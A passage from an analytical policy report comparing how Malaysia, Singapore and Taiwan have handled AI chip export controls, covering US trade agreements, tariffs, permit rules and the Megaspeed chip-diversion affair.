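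Taiwan made much the same promise, but its agreement adds specific duties on diversion, criminal enforcement, catch-all controls and intangible technology. The articles of Malaysia's agreement contain none of these and do not mention the Foreign Direct Product Rule. But Malaysia's promise is at least as broad as Taiwan's because it includes the word "all".

Malaysia's trade ministry (MITI) played the clause down. Eight days after the signing, its *Frequently Asked Questions About the Malaysia–USA’s Agreement on Reciprocal Trade* (2025) addressed the worry that the clause could undermine Malaysian sovereignty. The ministry answered that the article "merely states" that the two countries will cooperate on sensitive goods and technology, subject to Malaysian law, and that Malaysia already had a suitable law, the Strategic Trade Act 2010.

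That answer leaves out the promise to align. Hawkins and Wu wrote in their June 2026 Bloomberg report, *Taiwan mulling curbs on AI chip exports to China*, that Malaysia had agreed to fully match American curbs on AI processors. The agreement's text supports their reading better. It says Malaysia will act "through its domestic regulatory process", but that phrase describes only how Malaysia will align its rules.

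### The permit rule that came first

Malaysia introduced its main control on AI chips on 14 July 2025, more than three months before it signed the agreement. MITI announced that anyone exporting American high-performance AI chips, or moving them through Malaysia, would need a permit, even though the chips were not on Malaysia's list of controlled goods. Companies had to notify the authorities at least 30 days in advance, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Malaysia tightens rules on export of US AI chips* (2025).

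The legal text is narrower than the announcement because MITI used a catch-all provision that covers only activities related to weapons of mass destruction. *Malaysia implements export control measures on advanced AI chips* (Rahmat Lim & Partners, 2025) concludes that, on a plain reading, exporters need to give notice only if they know or have reason to suspect such a use. A company sending a server to a Chinese firm that wants to train a shopping chatbot might therefore not have to notify anyone. The law firm was unsure whether MITI would enforce the rule more broadly.

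In another respect, the legal text is broader than the announcement, because it covers advanced AI chips from any country and computers that contain them. The penalties are heavier than Taiwan's. An individual who knowingly breaks the rule faces up to ten years in prison, a fine of up to RM10 million (about $2.5 million), or both. An unintentional breach can lead to five years in prison.

Malaysia was under at least three kinds of American pressure when it adopted the rule. In March 2025 Tengku Zafrul Aziz, then trade minister, said Washington had asked Malaysia to watch shipments of Nvidia chips closely and make sure that servers reached their intended data centres, Taipei Times reported. He spoke about a week before Trump announced a 24% tariff on Malaysian goods, so the request predated the tariff talks.

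Malaysia also risked losing access to the chips. Its permit rule followed reports that the United States planned to block shipments of advanced Nvidia chips through countries such as Malaysia and Thailand. Malaysia was attracting data centres, so its government had good reason to show that it could police the chips itself.

The tariff talks had also begun by then and covered AI chips. The Sun's *Malaysia clarifies rare earth export terms with US under trade deal* places chip controls in the talks' section on economic and national security, and mentions the stricter measures of 14 July in that context. The United States set Malaysia's tariff at 19% less than three weeks after those measures.

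Malaysia introduced its permit rule before signing the agreement, but the negotiations may well have led to it. Malaysia probably offered the rule partly to get a better tariff, although the threat to its chip supply could have been reason enough.

### What became of the Malaysian agreement

In February 2026 the US Supreme Court struck down the 19% tariff on Malaysian goods. In March the new trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said the agreement was "not on hold" but "null and void", according to Free Malaysia Today's *Johari confirms Malaysia-US trade deal nullified* (2026). It had already faced a backlash in Malaysia, and Tengku Zafrul had acknowledged before leaving office that it was lopsided, according to Griffith University's *Malaysia and the United States*.

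But Malaysia did not formally withdraw. Five days after Johari's remarks were published, The Diplomat's *Malaysia Has Not Informed US of Withdrawal From Trade Deal* (2026) cited an American official who said Washington had received no notice of withdrawal. In June, Johari put it more mildly, telling parliament that neither side had ratified the agreement.

Johari also told parliament that the United States had proposed a 10% forced-labour tariff for Malaysia instead of 12.5%, in recognition of its commitments under the agreement. Malaysia still had no law against importing goods made with forced labour, according to The Star's *Malaysia-US trade rises 10.1% despite unratified pact, Johari tells Parliament* (2026). The lower rate took effect in July. Taiwan's vice premier gave the same explanation for Taiwan's 10% rate. The Malaysian case makes that explanation more credible, because Washington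 lowered the rate in return for a promise in an agreement that was not in force and that Malaysia's own minister had called void.

The next US tariff proposal, which USTR made in November, was much less generous. It included an 18% excess-capacity tariff for Malaysia, only two points below Singapore's. Added to the existing 10%, this could bring Malaysia's total to 28%, according to The Star's *US tariff on Malaysian goods could reach 28%* (2026). Taiwan's proposed cap is 15%, including the forced-labour duty. According to Malaysiakini's *'You promised us 19pct'* (2026), Johari now cited the agreement, arguing that Washington had promised 19% and that Malaysia should keep the benefit of having signed early.

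Hawkins and Wu wrote in June that it was unclear whether Malaysia had taken any steps to carry out its promise on export controls, and MITI declined to comment. This is only weak evidence that Malaysia would have ignored the clause, because less than four months passed between the signing and the Supreme Court ruling, a short time to rewrite export controls.

### Malaysia's response to the Megaspeed affair

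Malaysia became much more active in November 2026, after Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive over a relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company. American officials suspect the former executive of spying for China. Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, rents space in Malaysian data centres and has faced allegations of channelling Nvidia chips to Chinese users.

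On 12 November, Johari said Malaysia was considering a law to monitor data centres and their use of powerful chips. Applicants would have to disclose who operates a facility, where it is and how many AI processors it will bring in. But AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026) reports that Johari had no plans to investigate Speedmatrix and said he could see no law to use against a company that bought processors for its own use in data centres.

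He had difficulty because Malaysia does not require a licence to import AI chips or make data centres tell the government who their users are. People in the industry estimate that about half of Malaysia's 1.4 gigawatts of data centre capacity serves the Chinese market (Teoh, 2026, *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling*). A permit rule for exports does not cover Chinese companies that rent computing power from chips that stay in Malaysia.

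The ministry then began checking with customs whether anyone had re-exported imported chips. On 18 November, Johari told data centre operators to comply with the new American restrictions. The Malaysian government would notify 117 approved data centre projects once Washington officially communicated its requirements, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026).

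Data centres explain this urgency better than a trade agreement signed a year earlier. They accounted for RM95.8 billion (about $24 billion), or 43.9%, of the investment Malaysia approved in the first half of 2026. Bankers told Teoh that about half of financing deals for upcoming data centres had stalled while lenders waited for clarity from Washington. Malaysia needs American permission to get chips for these projects. Washington has less of this kind of leverage over Taiwan, which makes the chips.

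### Singapore's reliance on existing law

Hawkins and Wu reported in June that Singapore had shown no interest in AI chip controls of its own. That still seemed true in November, even after the Megaspeed affair and the new American licence requirement. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said that Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls, but would take "clear and firm" action against businesses that used Singapore to evade them or broke Singaporean law (Tham, 2026, *S'pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use*).

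Singapore has used ordinary criminal law in much the same way as Taiwanese prosecutors in Keelung, but earlier. By March 2025 it had charged three men with fraud for allegedly misleading Dell and Super Micro about who would use servers that went to Malaysia. The prosecution was still under way in June 2026.

Singapore's investigation of Megaspeed, which began in February 2025, shows how limited this approach can be. Police and customs officers looked into possible false declarations about server purchases. The former executive received a stern warning for giving the police inaccurate information, and Singapore barred her from returning. Singapore's authorities said they had received little information or help from US authorities.

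Singapore lets American officials inspect companies on its territory. In June 2025 the US Bureau of Industry and Security checked goods and documents at Megaspeed's site, and Wong offered to facilitate more checks. On 17 November 2026 the two governments agreed to work on practical arrangements for continued "trusted access" to American technology. For Washington, inspections could partly replace a Singaporean export control.

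A permit requirement at Singapore's ports would also miss most of the trade. Singapore accounted for 22% of Nvidia's global revenue from chip sales, but only 1% of the chips are used there, according to 2025 figures that Tham cites. Wong said the vast majority of the advanced chips recorded as sold to Singapore never enter the country. Companies in Taiwan build and ship the servers themselves, so a permit requirement there would cover far more of the trade.

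Singapore has joined Pax Silica, an American-led declaration on technology supply chains, according to the Stimson Center's *All-In on AI*. The declaration has more than a dozen signatories and is not a bargain over tariffs. Singapore has also faced American tariffs, even though the United States sells more to it than it buys from it. Tariff pressure by itself has therefore not led Singapore to control AI chips.

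### What the comparison suggests about Taiwan

| | Malaysia | Singapore | Taiwan |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Promise to align with American controls** | 26 October 2025 | none known | 12 February 2026 |
| **Status of the agreement** | signed; neither side had ratified it by June 2026 | no comparable agreement | signed; not in force in early December 2026 |
| **Its own AI chip control** | permit rule of 14 July 2025 | none | planned, with no start date |
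| **Other pressures** | threats to its chip supply, tariffs, the Megaspeed affair | a server fraud case, tariffs, the Megaspeed affair | server smuggling cases, tariffs, the military threat from China |

Malaysia's experience suggests that tariff negotiations do more than signed agreements to prompt export controls. Malaysia adopted its permit rule while it was negotiating tariffs, then apparently did little about export controls for a year after signing. Taiwan is also drafting its controls while Washington decides its tariffs and before its agreement is binding. If the same pattern holds, Taiwan's incentive to act may be strongest before the tariffs are final.

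Singapore is more useful for judging whether smuggling cases alone would have changed Taiwan's law. It had a prominent server case more than a year before Taiwan did, but no trade deal that called for new controls, and by November 2026 it had not adopted new controls. This somewhat weakens the argument that the Keelung case would soon have led Taiwan to act without a deal. The comparison is limited because China does not threaten to invade Singapore and few of the chips pass through Singapore's ports.

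The two governments that signed agreements also reacted differently to the Supreme Court ruling. Malaysia's minister declared the deal void within a month, while Taiwan's ministry kept citing its commitments and went on planning controls. Taiwan had more to lose, because chips, computers and related products make up more than 70% of its exports to the United States, whereas chips made up about 28% of Malaysia's in 2024, according to MITI's figures. The ruling left Washington free to put Section 232 tariffs on those goods. Taiwan also has its own security reasons to keep AI hardware from China, which the ruling did not affect.

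Malaysia's case should also make Taiwan cautious about expecting favourable treatment in return for cooperation. Under Malaysia's agreement, Washington may take cooperation on security into account when it administers its export controls, and Taiwan's agreement has a similar clause. Washington nevertheless imposed the November licence requirement on Malaysia, which had made a promise and adopted a permit rule, as well as on Singapore, which had done neither. American officials may have thought Malaysia's rule too weak to justify an exception. If so, Taiwan would need controls that catch smugglers as well as a longer list of controlled goods.

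These comparisons cannot show what caused Taiwan's plan. The three governments differ in their role in the chip trade, their relations with China and the skills of their regulators, among other things, and three cases are too few to separate the effects of these differences. Eco-Business' *The US-China AI chip war* argues that limited institutional capacity holds back many Southeast Asian governments more than a lack of political will does. The cases also influenced one another. The servers in Singapore's fraud case went to Malaysia, and the Megaspeed affair put pressure on both governments at once.

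The United States may also have sought export control clauses mainly from governments it already considered important to the chip trade. Even without an agreement, those governments would have faced American pressure and might have tightened their rules.

Thailand could soon provide another case. It had not yet signed its trade agreement on 17 November 2026, when Trump and Prime Minister Anutin Charnvirakul announced progress in the talks, according to International Business Times' *Trump Announces Thailand Tariff Pledge. $2.6 Billion In Farm Deals* (2026). If the final text includes a promise to align with American export controls, researchers could compare Thailand's rules before and after the signing. But Thailand is also subject to the November licence requirement, so it would be hard to tell whether the agreement or the requirement had caused any change.
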